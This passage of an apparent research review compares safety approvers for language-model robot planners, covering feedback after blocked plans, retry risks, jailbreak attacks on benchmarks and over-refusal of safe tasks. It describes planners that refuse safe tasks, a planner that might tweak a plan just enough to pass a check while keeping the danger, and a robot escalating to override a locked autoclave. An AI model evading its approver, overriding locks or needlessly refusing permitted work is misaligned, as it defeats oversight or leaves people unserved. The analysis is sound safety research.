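A robot using KnowNo may ask whether to microwave the plastic bowl or the metal one, as if both were acceptable. Given a rule against metal in microwaves, a robot using Jackson and Williams's newer method would choose the plastic bowl and explain why. Jackson and Williams accept that the robot may guess wrong if it hasn't noticed another bowl, and they suggest waiting for confirmation when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

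In a test of the method, 80 people watched a video of a man or woman at work asking a robot to steal a cash box. In one version, the robot asked whether to steal the green box or the red one. In the other, it explained that it could steal neither because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the refusal thought the theft less permissible (Bayes factor 18.7) and were much surer that the robot would think so too (Bayes factor about 12,900). The video with the question stopped before the robot had a chance to refuse, which probably enlarged the difference. The experiment also compared a question with a refusal, so it doesn't show how to word a question when the robot needs an answer.

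The board-game experiment provides some evidence on wording. In it, 58 people watched the robot respond to both requests with a mild question, such as "Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?", and with a direct rebuke. Neither response changed how permissible people thought the request was, perhaps because neither implied that the robot might comply. Viewers found the rebuke too harsh for the hint request, and it made the robot clearly less likeable. They found the mild question not quite harsh enough for the wallet request, but it reduced the robot's likeability less. Briggs and colleagues conclude that a robot should err towards mildness when it is unsure how serious the request is.

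A robot can therefore use a question to express doubt about the act while allowing for an innocent explanation. CATWAY's scripted request for clarification expresses no such doubt. For the unmarked bottle, Jackson and Williams's method can't sort the meanings in advance, because whether the errand is permissible depends on the answer. The robot could state its condition in its question: "I can take it in if it's safe for them to drink. What's in it?"

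## What happens after a plan is blocked

When an approver blocks a plan, the system can end the task, repair the plan or have the planner try again. Ending the task makes sense if the instruction itself is harmful, but many blocked plans have only one mistake. If the plan for the bottle errand leaves out only the knock at the bedroom door, ending the task leaves someone without water. A retry could fix the plan, but it also gives the approver another chance to miss a hazard.

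### What to send back to the planner

Approvers differ in how much they return with a block. For the missing knock, the planner might receive any of these:

| Reply | Content |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Blocked |
| Broken rule | The robot must knock before entering an occupied bedroom |
| First failing step | Step 5, "go to the bedroom", has no knock before it |
| Diagnosis | Someone is in the bedroom and the room is private, so entering without a knock would intrude on them |
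| Edited plan | The same plan with a knock inserted before step 5 |

The action and commit gates that Zhu and colleagues built refuse without giving a reason, because the fast models behind them produce only a score. The planner has instructions to observe the scene again and propose a materially different plan, but no information about what was wrong with the last one. *VeriPlan* (2025) describes a planning tool that returns the broken rules to both the planner and the user. In *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026), the planner also receives a trace of the violation, which can show, for example, that one machine started moving before the machine that should have gone first.

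*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from SELP's, provides the best test of whether it helps to tell a planner why its plan was blocked. Its system, VIRF, checks plans against safety rules written in formal logic. A language model drafted the rules from safety documents, citing the sentences it relied on, and an expert approved or corrected each one. When a plan breaks a rule, VIRF uses the proof to diagnose which facts combined to cause the danger, for example that the microwave is on and the pot is metal, so there is a spark hazard. The planner then revises the plan.

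Wu and colleagues ran VIRF on SafeAgentBench with and without the diagnosis:

| Set-up | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed | Safe tasks refused | Average correction rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% | 16.5% | none |
| Language models as critics | 7.6% | 57.3% | 18.9% | 1.98 |
| VIRF, bare refusal | 0% | 63.4% | 33.0% | 1.3 |
| VIRF, diagnosis | 0% | 77.3% | 20.2% | 1.1 |
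| Reasoning planner given the diagnosis, no full loop | 0% | 76.8% | 14.4% | none |

Both versions of VIRF stopped every hazardous action, so the diagnosis made no difference to safety. But the planner gave up on a third of the safe tasks after bare refusals and on a fifth when it received a diagnosis. The last row suggests that further rounds add little after one good diagnosis. The 0% rate of hazardous actions depends on accurate information about the scene, which Wu and colleagues supplied as a hand-checked description. Their own perception system was only 76.3% accurate.

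Earlier experiments on planning puzzles found less benefit from detailed feedback. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a model solved 37 of 50 problems when a validator reported only that a plan was invalid, and 43 when the validator identified the first error. Listing every error did no better. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that asking the same question again, without mentioning the failed attempt, gave comparable gains as long as a reliable verifier checked each answer.

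The results probably differ because a puzzle's rules are all in the prompt, so "invalid" can only mean "try again". When an approver refuses a household plan without giving a reason, the objection could be to the plan or to the whole task, so giving up is reasonable.

### Letting the checker edit the plan

An approver that can identify what is wrong with a plan could also fix it. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) describes a system that does this. A language model translates the task into a temporal-logic formula, then goes through the plan one action at a time. Using up to five actions on either side as context, it decides whether to keep the action, move it, remove it or add a missing step before it. It repeats these passes until the plan stops changing, with no fixed limit on their number. Given a plan for making tea that pours twice and never adds tea, the system adds a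 tea bag and removes the second pour.

Grigorev and colleagues compared the edited plans with reference plans for household tasks. With Claude as the checker, ordering errors fell from 16.48 per plan to 9.47, but missing actions fell only from 10.28 to 10.17. A very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, left 15.12 ordering errors and increased missing actions to 11.18. The logical formula contributed little, since Claude reduced ordering errors to 9.80 without it.

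These figures measure the quality of plans, not their safety, but the weak result on missing actions is a concern for safety because Grigorev and colleagues report that the actions planners leave out include safety checks. VerifyLLM's narrow view is another problem. In PROTEA's toast-making plan, 15 steps separate putting the paper in the frying pan from lighting the stove, so VerifyLLM would never check both actions together.

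A checker that edits plans also acts as a second planner, and in VerifyLLM no separate component approves its edits. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tests a loop that keeps the two roles separate. A judge marks actions to remove and missing steps, with a reason for each, and a planner makes the changes. The loop ends when the judge has no more objections or after five rounds.

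One study used repeated review by a judge model to clean up 1,408 actions from people's recorded demonstrations of household tasks. One round was enough for 62% of the sequences, while 89% needed at most two and 96.5% at most three. Repeated review also caught more errors. Gemini 2.5 found 74% of them in a single pass and 89% over several rounds when it was also the planner, and 99% of the actions it flagged were real errors. Judges sometimes objected to good steps. One flagged picking up a second plate as redundant when the task was to set a dinner table.

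A limit of three rounds would therefore have made little difference here. But a sequence counted as finished once the judge had no more objections, and even the best judge missed about one error in ten. After the fifth round, the loop returns the latest plan even if the judge still objects to it. That is acceptable for cleaning training data, but a robot's approver needs to block such a plan by default.

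### Correcting a plan while the planner is still writing it

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before their final plan, and an error near the start can shape everything after it. *SafeInferCom* describes a way to check the plan during this reasoning:

1. When the model writes a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", software pauses it.
2. On a side branch, the same model writes out the plan that its reasoning so far implies.
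3. A formal verifier checks this plan, and the software discards the branch.
4. If the plan is valid, generation stops and the robot uses it. If the plan is safe but incomplete, the model carries on.
5. If the plan breaks a rule, the software adds the first failing step and the reason to the model's working. After the same violation at three checks in a row, it tells the model to rethink its whole approach.

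Stopping early helps because models often abandon good plans. On an elevator-scheduling puzzle, 84.4% of the largest model's failures came after a valid plan had appeared in its reasoning.

The main test used 500 puzzle problems, and a second used household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator. The planners were versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of problems that ended with a valid plan.

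| Method | Puzzles, 14B | Puzzles, 32B | Household, 14B | Household, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no feedback | 54.8 | 82.8 | 20.0 | 34.0 |
| Feedback on finished plans, up to three rounds | 83.2 | 92.6 | not reported | not reported |
| SafeInferCom | 78.2 | 93.2 | 59.0 | 52.0 |
| SafeInferCom with up to three rounds | 90.8 | 98.4 | 69.0 | 61.0 |

Interrupting the model was no better than waiting for a finished plan and returning the errors, but doing both worked better than either alone. On the household tasks, doing both used more than six times as many tokens as a single attempt. Sometimes the model repeated the same mistake until its budget ran out. A "violation" in the puzzles was usually an impossible action, such as moving a block that had another on top of it, so the results are better evidence about repairing plans than about preventing harm.

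### Keeping the safe part of an instruction

All these methods keep the original goal, which is a mistake if part of the goal is harmful. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* presents RuleGraph, which changes the goal before it plans. One of its examples is an instruction to put a remote control, two books and a cup on the couch, switch on the television, and balance an open bottle on top of it while it runs. RuleGraph works as follows:

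1. Before it receives any instruction, a language model turns six general principles, such as respecting privacy and keeping exits clear, into rules about the objects in this house. The rules are conditional: "never touch a person while holding a knife", not "never touch a person".
2. A second model call divides the instruction into parts without changing the wording.
3. A judge labels each part legitimate or illegitimate in the context of the whole instruction. It also looks for parts that are harmless alone but dangerous together, and removes as few as it can to break the combination. Here it rejects the bottle.
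4. The system selects the rules that bear on the instruction and drops any that would make a legitimate part impossible.
5. Another model call writes a safe goal from the legitimate parts: the objects on the couch and the television on. The judge checks that reaching this goal would not bring back the harm. If it would, RuleGraph refuses the instruction.
6. For each remaining rule, a planner writes a separate plan to reach the whole safe goal. Software checks that the actions are possible, and the judge checks the plan against that one rule. If the plan fails, the planner revises it, for up to seven rounds.
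7. The system combines the plans two at a time. Each combination needs a new plan that satisfies both sets of rules, with the same checks and the same limit, until one plan satisfies every rule.
8. If any of these loops fails, the system revises the goal and starts planning again. It refuses if the new goal is unsafe, impossible or no different from the old one.

In the living room, the three remaining rules protect the bottle, the remote control and a book from being hidden or displaced, and they lead to three different plans. RuleGraph combines the first two, then combines the result with the third, and the judge approves the final version.

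The judge never receives the planner's explanation of how each plan avoids harm, so a persuasive argument can't make up for a dangerous plan.

The bottle example depends heavily on step 3. The three remaining rules concern misplaced belongings, so if the judge had accepted the bottle, none of them would have addressed liquid above a running television. Step 4 could make such an error worse by dropping a rule that conflicts with a part the judge wrongly accepted. The main remaining protection would then be the check on the goal in step 5.

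The researchers tested RuleGraph on 70 instructions that were entirely harmful and 97 longer ones, most of which mixed legitimate requests with a harmful one. Attack success is the share of instructions whose harmful outcome appeared in the final plan. Task success requires doing every legitimate part of an instruction and nothing harmful, or refusing if no part is legitimate. SafePlan is an earlier system from SafeGate's developers that screens the instruction and then checks the plan.

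| Approver | Attack success, harmful set | Attack success, mixed set | Task success, harmful set | Task success, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.57% | 100% | 1.43% | 0% |
| Judge with a single plan | 4.29% | 14.43% | 87.14% | 18.56% |
| RoboGuard | 5.71% | 9.28% | 82.86% | 16.49% |
| SafePlan | 2.86% | 5.15% | 94.29% | 19.59% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 0% | 98.57% | 83.51% |

RoboGuard and SafePlan accept or reject an instruction as a whole, so they were bound to score badly on the mixed set. The judge with a single plan is a fairer comparison, because it could send the plan back for up to seven rounds. It did no better, presumably because the planner kept writing plans for the original goal.

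In an ablation of RuleGraph, the researchers had one planner and one judge handle all the rules together and kept every other stage. Task success on the mixed set was 67.01% and attack success was 2.06%, so splitting the instruction and changing the goal seem to account for most of the improvement over the single-plan judge. Planning rule by rule added 16.5 percentage points of task success, but it changed the attack results by only two instructions out of 97.

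RuleGraph also blocked every attack from an adversary who could observe its intermediate decisions, while the attack success rate against the other approvers rose to between 5.71% and 10%. It refused none of 40 entirely safe instructions. These results are good, but the samples are small, and no successful attacks in 97 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 3%. The method could also be slow, because the living-room example needs five planning loops, which allows up to 35 proposals before any change of goal.

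A robot that completes only part of an instruction should tell the person what it left out. Otherwise they may assume it has done everything.

### Each retry is another chance to miss a hazard

Suppose an approver misses 5% of unsafe plans and the planner keeps proposing unsafe ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of k plans gets through is:

P = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

For five plans this is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. For ten it is 40%.

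A planner will usually propose some safe plans too, and the loop ends when the approver accepts a plan. The table below assumes the same 5% miss rate, an approver that never blocks a safe plan, and up to five attempts.

| Share of proposals that are unsafe | Unsafe plan runs, one attempt | Unsafe plan runs, up to five attempts | Share of accepted plans that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
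| 50% | 2.5% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 16.9% | 31.0% |
| 100% | 5.0% | 22.6% | 100% |

Retrying is dangerous unless the planner is usually safe, in which case it carries almost no risk. Zhu and colleagues' logs fit this pattern. At most two unsafe actions got past any one gate when the planner was GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but between 25 and 33 got past the action gate when it was the weaker GPT-6 Luna.

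The last column also means that a plan accepted after many failures deserves less trust than one accepted on the first attempt. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same relationship for mathematics problems, and human experts confirmed that answers that passed only after more attempts were more often wrong. For programming tasks, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that further attempts eventually did more harm than good when wrong answers were penalized. The easy tasks had already succeeded within a few tries, so the remaining tasks were those where a wrong answer was most likely to pass.

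In practice, an approver's misses aren't independent. A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same plan every time, so resubmitting an unchanged plan achieves nothing, and the 23% is too high for approvers that use fixed rules. But a planner that receives reasons can change its plan just enough to pass the check without removing the danger. For example, a planner told that RoboGuard's formula bars only the command to go to the bedroom might propose inspecting the bedroom lamp instead. Detailed feedback can help a planner find gaps in the rules as well as fix its plan, so the approver should check the whole revised plan again, not only the step it objected to.

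### When to stop trying

Most designs limit the number of attempts, but they differ in what happens at the limit.

| System | Limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| VeriPlan | Three plans | The user can change the rules and start again |
| Judge-planner loop | Five rounds | The loop returns the latest plan, even if the judge objects |
| VIRF | A fixed number of rounds | The task ends |
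| SafeGate | A fixed number of repairs | The authorisation becomes a rejection |
| RuleGraph | Seven rounds per loop | The system revises the goal or refuses |
| Zhu and colleagues' action and commit gates | None set by the gates | The planner decides whether to give up |

SafeGate has the right default, because running out of attempts never counts as approval. Its verifier identifies the step, the action and the condition that failed. Obi and colleagues don't specify how many repairs SafeGate allows or report how many blocked plans pass after repair.

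VeriPlan's users can also make rules less strict between rounds. This is reasonable for preferences, such as finishing the dishes before the laundry, but for safety rules it would let an impatient user get a dangerous plan approved by relaxing the rule that blocked it.

The risks in the table are a reason to keep the limit low. If half of all tasks belong in the 10% row and half in the 90% row, a task that has been blocked twice in a row has about a 99% chance of belonging in the 90% row. Further attempts are then much more dangerous than the first. A limit of two or three attempts would fit this calculation and the number of rounds that VIRF and the judge-planner loop needed.

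Stopping is harder once the robot has begun to move. If SafeGate's monitor detects a violation during the task, it halts the robot and rejects every later action, so the planner can't override the halt. But a robot that halts with a hot pan in its gripper is still a hazard. RoboGuard's fallback, which returns the safety formula without a plan, has a similar weakness. It would be better to approve in advance a safe way to stop, such as putting the pan down on a clear surface, much as the Simplex architecture switches to a simpler controller.

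### When another plan can't help

Replanning works when the robot has a safe way to do the task and enough information to find it. *Cybo-Waiter* (2026), a framework for humanoid robots, replans when a step's preconditions aren't met, when a step fails, or when the robot is unsure of what its cameras show. The robot may first look again or retry the step with small changes. If it needs a new plan, it keeps the completed steps. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) plans one phase of a task at a time and replans if the route fails its check, or if the arm gets stuck or comes closer to an obstacle than expected. Checking each phase before it starts is worthwhile because a plan is easy to change before the robot makes a movement it can't undo.

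If the approver blocks a plan because it does not know something, such as what is in an unmarked bottle, a new plan will not help. The robot has to look again or ask.

To make this distinction, the approver needs a verdict of "unknown" as well as "safe" and "unsafe". Many planning languages treat anything not on record as false, so a bottle with no recorded hazard counts as harmless. VIRF's logic treats the hazard as unknown, so the system asks the user, adds the answer to its knowledge and checks the plan again. When Wu and colleagues gave the system contradictory or incomplete facts, such as an object recorded as both plastic and metal, it asked a question every time instead of going ahead.

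When a robot asks for clarification, a confirmation alone doesn't supply the missing fact. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, however, every such request got only a confirmation, to keep the methods comparable.

Sometimes the robot needs a person to do something rather than answer a question. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) includes a laboratory robot that has permission to open an autoclave, a machine that sterilises equipment with hot steam. The robot pulls the handle, but the door stays locked. It presses the release button and pulls again, then turns the manual override key and pulls a third time. Each attempt is a new plan that goes further towards overriding a lock that may be there for a reason. In the benchmark, the correct response is to stop, leave the machine in standby and call a technician.

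## Harm prevented and safe tasks refused

An approver strict enough to stop a robot from forcing a locked autoclave may also stop it from opening an ordinary cupboard. Most developers use their own robot, tasks and planner to measure the harm prevented and the safe tasks refused, so their figures are hard to compare. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested six approvers with the same planner and tasks.

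### Six approvers on one planner

The robot attempted 300 unsafe and 300 safe household instructions from SafeAgentBench in more than 80 simulated floor plans. Wang and colleagues ran the whole test with GPT-4o as the planner and then with DeepSeek-V3.2. They presented the unsafe instructions through three template-based and two automated attacks meant to get past a model's safety training.

Of the six approvers, EMBGuard is a small trained judge, RoboGuard checks plans against constraints written in temporal logic, AgentSpec compares each action with hand-written rules, and RoboSafe writes a test for each action. Llama Guard 3 Vision is a classifier that Meta trained to flag unsafe conversations with chatbots. In MADRA, several language-model agents debate whether an instruction is safe.

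The table shows average percentages over the five attacks for the versions that read only text. "Missed" is the share of attacks in which the approver never intervened, and "harm" is the share that ended in the dangerous outcome.

| Approver | What it checks | Missed, GPT-4o | Harm, GPT-4o | Missed, DeepSeek | Harm, DeepSeek | Safe tasks blocked, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | – | 47.74 | – | 41.91 | – |
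| Llama Guard | Instruction | 40.00 | 20.10 | 40.31 | 17.69 | 2.68 |
| Llama Guard | Plan | 44.42 | 21.18 | 48.33 | 20.17 | 18.39 |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | 33.07 | 19.72 | 32.06 | 17.47 | 18.06 |
| EMBGuard | Plan | 38.04 | 19.62 | 40.29 | 18.21 | 26.76 |
| MADRA | Instruction | 22.08 | 13.41 | 47.91 | 24.60 | 5.67 |
| RoboGuard | Plan | 82.05 | 23.85 | 92.67 | 23.70 | 3.34 |
| AgentSpec | Action | 80.47 | 35.55 | 79.86 | 31.56 | 3.68 |
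| RoboSafe | Action | 7.24 | 5.75 | 22.54 | 15.07 | 74.92 |

With GPT-4o as the planner, RoboSafe cut the harm rate from 47.74% to 5.75% but intercepted 91% of the safe tasks. AgentSpec intercepted only 3.36% of safe tasks, but the harm rate remained at 35.55%.

In Wang and colleagues' test, some approvers were better than others at both preventing harm and letting safe tasks through. With GPT-4o, Llama Guard's instruction check allowed less harm (20.10%) and blocked fewer safe tasks (2.68%) than AgentSpec. With DeepSeek, it allowed 2.6 percentage points more harm than RoboSafe but blocked about one twenty-eighth as many safe tasks. These figures support only a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that good defence and good usability are "inherently coupled", so that a designer has to give up some of one to get more of the other.

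Llama Guard's instruction check also came first in the overall ranking with both planners, and RoboSafe came last. The ranking is an unweighted average of five measures, two about harm, two about safe tasks and one about speed. Anyone who cared mainly about harm would rank the approvers differently, since a fifth of the attacks still succeeded against Llama Guard. Every unsafe instruction in the test was part of an attack, and Llama Guard may partly have been responding to suspicious wording. An honest request to take an unmarked bottle to the bedroom has no such wording, so the ranking is weak evidence about which approver would catch that kind of danger.

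Without an approver, the GPT-4o planner completed only 64.77% of the safe tasks. With AgentSpec the robot completed 63.76%, or about three fewer tasks out of 300. With RoboSafe it completed 11.33%, or 34 tasks, although only 27 tasks ran without an interception. The robot must have finished at least seven tasks after an interception, presumably because RoboSafe can insert a corrective action and let the robot continue. An interception is therefore not always a refusal, though RoboSafe's interceptions usually ended the task.

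MADRA's results depended heavily on the planner. It missed 22% of attacks with GPT-4o and 48% with DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacks differed, because some of them adapt to the planner. That can explain only part of the difference at most, because MADRA's miss rate also rose from 30% to 61% on a template attack, which doesn't adapt. The miss rates of Llama Guard and EMBGuard changed by less than one percentage point on the same instructions. MADRA's debate may be unreliable, or the debating agents may have used a different model in the second test.

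### Which RoboSafe was tested

RoboSafe's 91% is hard to reconcile with its developers' own evaluation, in which robots with RoboSafe completed 89% of SafeAgentBench's safe tasks. Wang and colleagues cite the version presented at a workshop of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. That version's abstract describes an approver that uses the robot's "multimodal observations", meaning images as well as text. But Wang and colleagues classify RoboSafe as text-only and describe its tests as grounded in the simulator's state. They don't specify which model wrote those tests or what RoboSafe's memory of earlier cases contained. So they seem to have evaluated a text-only adaptation of the workshop version.

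The planners also differed. Without an approver, GPT-4o completed 96.2% of safe tasks in the developers' planning set-ups, but far fewer when Wang and colleagues had it write low-level actions directly. Clumsier plans may contain more odd steps that an approver would object to.

The two studies agree much more closely on harm than on safe tasks. RoboSafe failed to stop 4.8% of dangerous tasks in its developers' tests and 5.75% in the benchmark. AgentSpec reduced harm by about a fifth in the RoboSafe study and by about a quarter in the benchmark. Until somebody runs the original RoboSafe on both planners, neither the 89% nor the 91% figure for safe tasks is a reliable guide to how it would treat a household's ordinary requests.

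### Checking instructions, plans and images

Llama Guard and EMBGuard each checked instructions in one version and plans in another, so comparing the versions shows the effect of where the check is placed. Plan checks blocked many more safe tasks. For Llama Guard, the share of safe tasks blocked rose from 2.68% to 21.67% with GPT-4o as the planner and to 18.39% with DeepSeek. Wang and colleagues suggest that the verbs in a detailed plan look riskier out of context. For example, a request for a sandwich sounds harmless, but the plan has the robot pick up a knife. The extra refusals did not reduce average harm, which stayed within 2.5 points for both judges and both planners.

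However, the miss rates of plan checks varied much less from one type of attack to another. With GPT-4o, Llama Guard missed between 14% and 68% of attacks when it checked instructions, but between 40% and 49% when it checked plans. EMBGuard's range narrowed from 7%–65% to 34%–44%. An attacker chooses the wording of an instruction, but a dangerous plan looks much the same whatever wording produced it. Against requests disguised as harmless ones, the harm rate was 14.72% with Llama Guard's plan check and 24.75% with its instruction check. A robot whose attackers can choose their method might therefore be safer with a plan check, despite the averages.

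Wang and colleagues also gave both judges the robot's camera view. The table shows, in per cent, how this affected plan checks with GPT-4o as the planner.

| Plan check | Attacks missed | Harm | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, text | 44.42 | 21.18 | 21.67 | 53.00 |
| Llama Guard, text and image | 66.11 | 34.11 | 11.71 | 57.86 |
| EMBGuard, text | 38.04 | 19.62 | 31.10 | 45.82 |
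| EMBGuard, text and image | 66.23 | 31.15 | 19.40 | 50.50 |

Adding the image made both judges intervene less often on both attacks and safe tasks. Llama Guard intervened on attacks 2.6 times as often as on safe tasks when given only text, and 2.9 times as often with the image. For EMBGuard the ratio fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Neither judge became much better or worse at telling attacks from safe tasks, so adding the image had much the same effect as raising the threshold for intervening. Wang and colleagues think this happens because most of the picture shows ordinary household objects, which make the judge more likely to answer "safe".

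That is a reason to test image-based approvers carefully, but it is weak evidence against using cameras. Most of SafeAgentBench's instructions state the hazard outright, such as pouring water on a laptop, so an image adds little. An image could help more when the instruction doesn't mention the hazard, such as when a power strip lies under the plant that the robot is about to water.

### The delay

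An approver also adds time, even to safe tasks. With GPT-4o, AgentSpec's rules added almost no time per task, and Llama Guard and EMBGuard added between 0.12 and 0.60 seconds. RoboGuard added 7.59 seconds, MADRA 9.72 and RoboSafe 22.81. An eight-second wait before a robot sets off is tolerable. RoboSafe's 23 seconds are harder to accept because RoboSafe checks every action, which pauses the robot repeatedly.

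The latency ratios, which compare the time whole tasks took with and without an approver, were 2.77 for RoboGuard and 4.45 for RoboSafe with GPT-4o as the planner. With DeepSeek, they were 15.05 and 20.40. An approver's ratio with one planner therefore poorly predicts its ratio with another. RoboSafe's ratios also understate the delay it adds, because it cut most of the safe tasks short.

An approver stops an attack sooner when it checks the instruction than when it checks the plan. Llama Guard's text-only instruction check ended a blocked task in 2% to 6% of the time the robot would have taken with no approver, while its plan check took 30% to 88%. RoboGuard sometimes took nearly four times as long as the unguarded robot, because it sent rejected plans back to the planner before ending the task.

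### Three different results for RoboGuard

RoboGuard's results seem to contradict one another. In Ravichandran and colleagues' tests, fewer than 3% of the attacks prepared without access to RoboGuard led to harmful behaviour. Obi and colleagues compared it with their system, SafeGate, and found that RoboGuard authorised 39 of 100 unsafe commands. In the six-approver benchmark, RoboGuard missed 82.05% of attacks on the GPT-4o planner, but only 23.85% ended in harm.

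| | RoboGuard's own tests | SafeGate's test | Six-approver benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Privacy, no physical harm, no hazardous areas | A set written in advance | Safety constraints, not listed |
| Unsafe tasks | Seven harmful behaviours, each phrased ten ways | 100 commands for manipulation, navigation and assistance | 300 household tasks |
| Robot | Drives, looks and answers questions | Varies with the command | Has 17 household skills |
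| World | An accurate map of regions and objects | A written description of the scene | A household simulator |
| Attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Measure | Harmful behaviour carried out | Unsafe commands authorised | Attacks missed, and attacks ending in harm |
| Safe tasks blocked | 0 of 10 | 21 of 83 | 3.34% (DeepSeek) |

The results differ partly because they use different measures. The 82% is the rate of failures to step in, while the 3% is the rate of harm. Comparing harm rates is fairer, but still shows a large gap. RoboGuard prevented nearly all the harm in its own tests (from 92.3% to 2.3%) and half in the benchmark (from 47.74% to 23.85%).

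The tasks and rules probably account for much of that gap. RoboGuard's original rules suit a robot that drives around an office. Half of SafeAgentBench's ten hazard types concern property, so a robot that smashed a vase might not break any of RoboGuard's rules. A map of regions and objects is enough to keep a robot out of a construction site, but it may lack facts such as whether the microwave is on.

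SafeGate's test also removed the finished plan that RoboGuard was designed to check. Obi and colleagues applied RoboGuard's constraints to the command instead. Some of the hazards also lay in missing information, which RoboGuard can't ask for. RoboGuard authorised 28 of a separate set of 30 simulated hazards, including all 20 that involved missing information or a danger arising after the task.

The 82% figure needs caution because it doesn't fit the reported fall in harm. It implies that RoboGuard intervened in only 18% of attacks, so it can't have lowered the harm rate by more than 18 points, but the rate fell by almost 24. The mismatch is larger with DeepSeek, where RoboGuard intervened in 7% of attacks and the harm rate fell by 18 points.

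Wang and colleagues attribute the low harm rate to replanning, but an approver can't trigger replanning without intervening. They may not have counted an intervention when RoboGuard sent a plan back and accepted the next one. If so, RoboGuard detected more than 18% of the attacks and interfered with more than 3.34% of the safe tasks. The replanning also departs from the published algorithm, which returns the safety formula when a plan fails.

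The three results are therefore compatible. RoboGuard works very well when its rules cover the hazards and its map contains the relevant facts, but much less well in a varied household. For a home robot, the halving of harm measured on the benchmark is a better guide than the original 3%. The share of safe tasks RoboGuard would block is uncertain, with estimates from 3% to 25%.

### When most instructions are safe

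These tests contain about as many unsafe tasks as safe ones, but a household robot would receive mostly safe requests. The difference matters a great deal. Let b be the share of instructions that are unsafe, m the missed-hazard rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of stops that are justified is then:

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 instructions are unsafe. SafeGate stopped 6 of the 83 safe tasks in its own benchmark, so at that rate it would needlessly stop about 72 of the 990 safe instructions (990 × 6/83). The table applies the same calculation to the other systems that Obi and colleagues tested.

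| Approver | Safe tasks stopped in the test | Needless stops per 1,000 instructions | Unsafe instructions let through, out of 10 | Stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 6 of 83 | 72 | 0 | 12% |
| SELP | 12 of 83 | 143 | 2.6 | 5% |
| RoboGuard | 21 of 83 | 250 | 3.9 | 2% |
| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 40 of 83 | 477 | 0 | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted directly | 73 of 83 | 871 | 0 | 1% |

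In the benchmark, where unsafe tasks outnumbered safe ones, 94% of SafeGate's stops were justified. Here only 12% are, although its error rates are the same. A user who gets seven needless stops for each useful one may start to ignore them. Even an approver that caught every unsafe instruction would need a false-positive rate of about 1% for half its stops to be justified. These estimates are rough, since 6 out of 83 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 15%, or between 30 and 150 needless stops.

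A needless stop can be a question or a refusal. SafeGate's 72 needless stops would consist of about 48 questions and 24 refusals, while all 477 of GPT-4o's would be questions. One way to compare them is to use Derner's losses from CATWAY, which are 1 for a needless question, 4 for refusing a clear instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe instruction and 20 for executing one. The total loss per 1,000 instructions would then be about 144 for SafeGate and about 479 for GPT-4o.

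Without an approver, a robot that obeyed all ten unsafe instructions would incur a total penalty of 200. On these values, SafeGate is better than having no approver, but direct prompting of GPT-4o is worse. If the penalty for executing an unsafe instruction is 100, a value that Derner also considered, the total without an approver is 1,000 and both approvers are better than none. The decision to use an approver therefore depends on its accuracy, how common unsafe instructions are, and how bad their results would be. Many more needless questions are acceptable from a robot that handles medicine than from one that sorts laundry.

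### A second component or a strict threshold

Not all of these needless stops result from separating the planner from the approver. SafeGate and the directly prompted GPT-4o both judge a command before planning begins, using the same model and the same information, yet SafeGate made far fewer needless stops. The difference comes from how each turns a possible hazard into a decision.

Wang and colleagues' results for Llama Guard also suggest that separation does not cause most needless refusals. Llama Guard was separate from the planner in every version they tested, but with GPT-4o it blocked between 1.67% and 21.67% of safe tasks, depending on where it was applied and whether it received an image.

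Planners also refuse safe tasks without an approver. In the household tests of VIRF, the system that explains broken rules to the planner, the planner alone refused 16.5% of safe tasks. Only refusals beyond the planner's own should be attributed to adding an approver.

Derner's experiments come closest to testing separation directly. The small models executed 92% of clear household tasks immediately when they chose a response in a separate call, and 90% when the first step of their own plan indicated their choice. This small gap may be an artefact, because one configuration exceeded its output limit on about a fifth of its household plans, and Derner counted each unreadable plan as a question.

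Moving the decision into a separate call therefore didn't make these models more reluctant to act. But in this experiment the separate decision replaced the planner's own, while a robot with an approver would normally have both the planner's decision and the approver's. The models also judged only the instruction, and checking the plan might produce more false alarms.

A better experiment would use the same planner and safe tasks in four set-ups:

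1. The planner decides for itself whether to act.
2. It passes its plan to a dummy approver that always agrees. Any extra failures come from the machinery, such as time limits or unreadable output.
3. It passes its plan to a second call of the same model, which has the same rules and information and can block the plan.
4. It passes its plan to a different model or a set of formal rules.

The researchers would adjust the thresholds until set-ups 1, 3 and 4 missed the same share of unsafe plans, then count the safe tasks each refused. The difference between set-ups 1 and 3, minus any failures that also appeared in set-up 2, would be the number of extra refusals caused by having a second component. Running set-up 3 at several thresholds would show how many more safe tasks it refuses as it becomes stricter. The planner would need to give a probability of danger along with its plan, because a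 yes or no has no threshold to adjust. The safe tasks should include many that involve knives, stoves, medicine and people, where false alarms are most likely.

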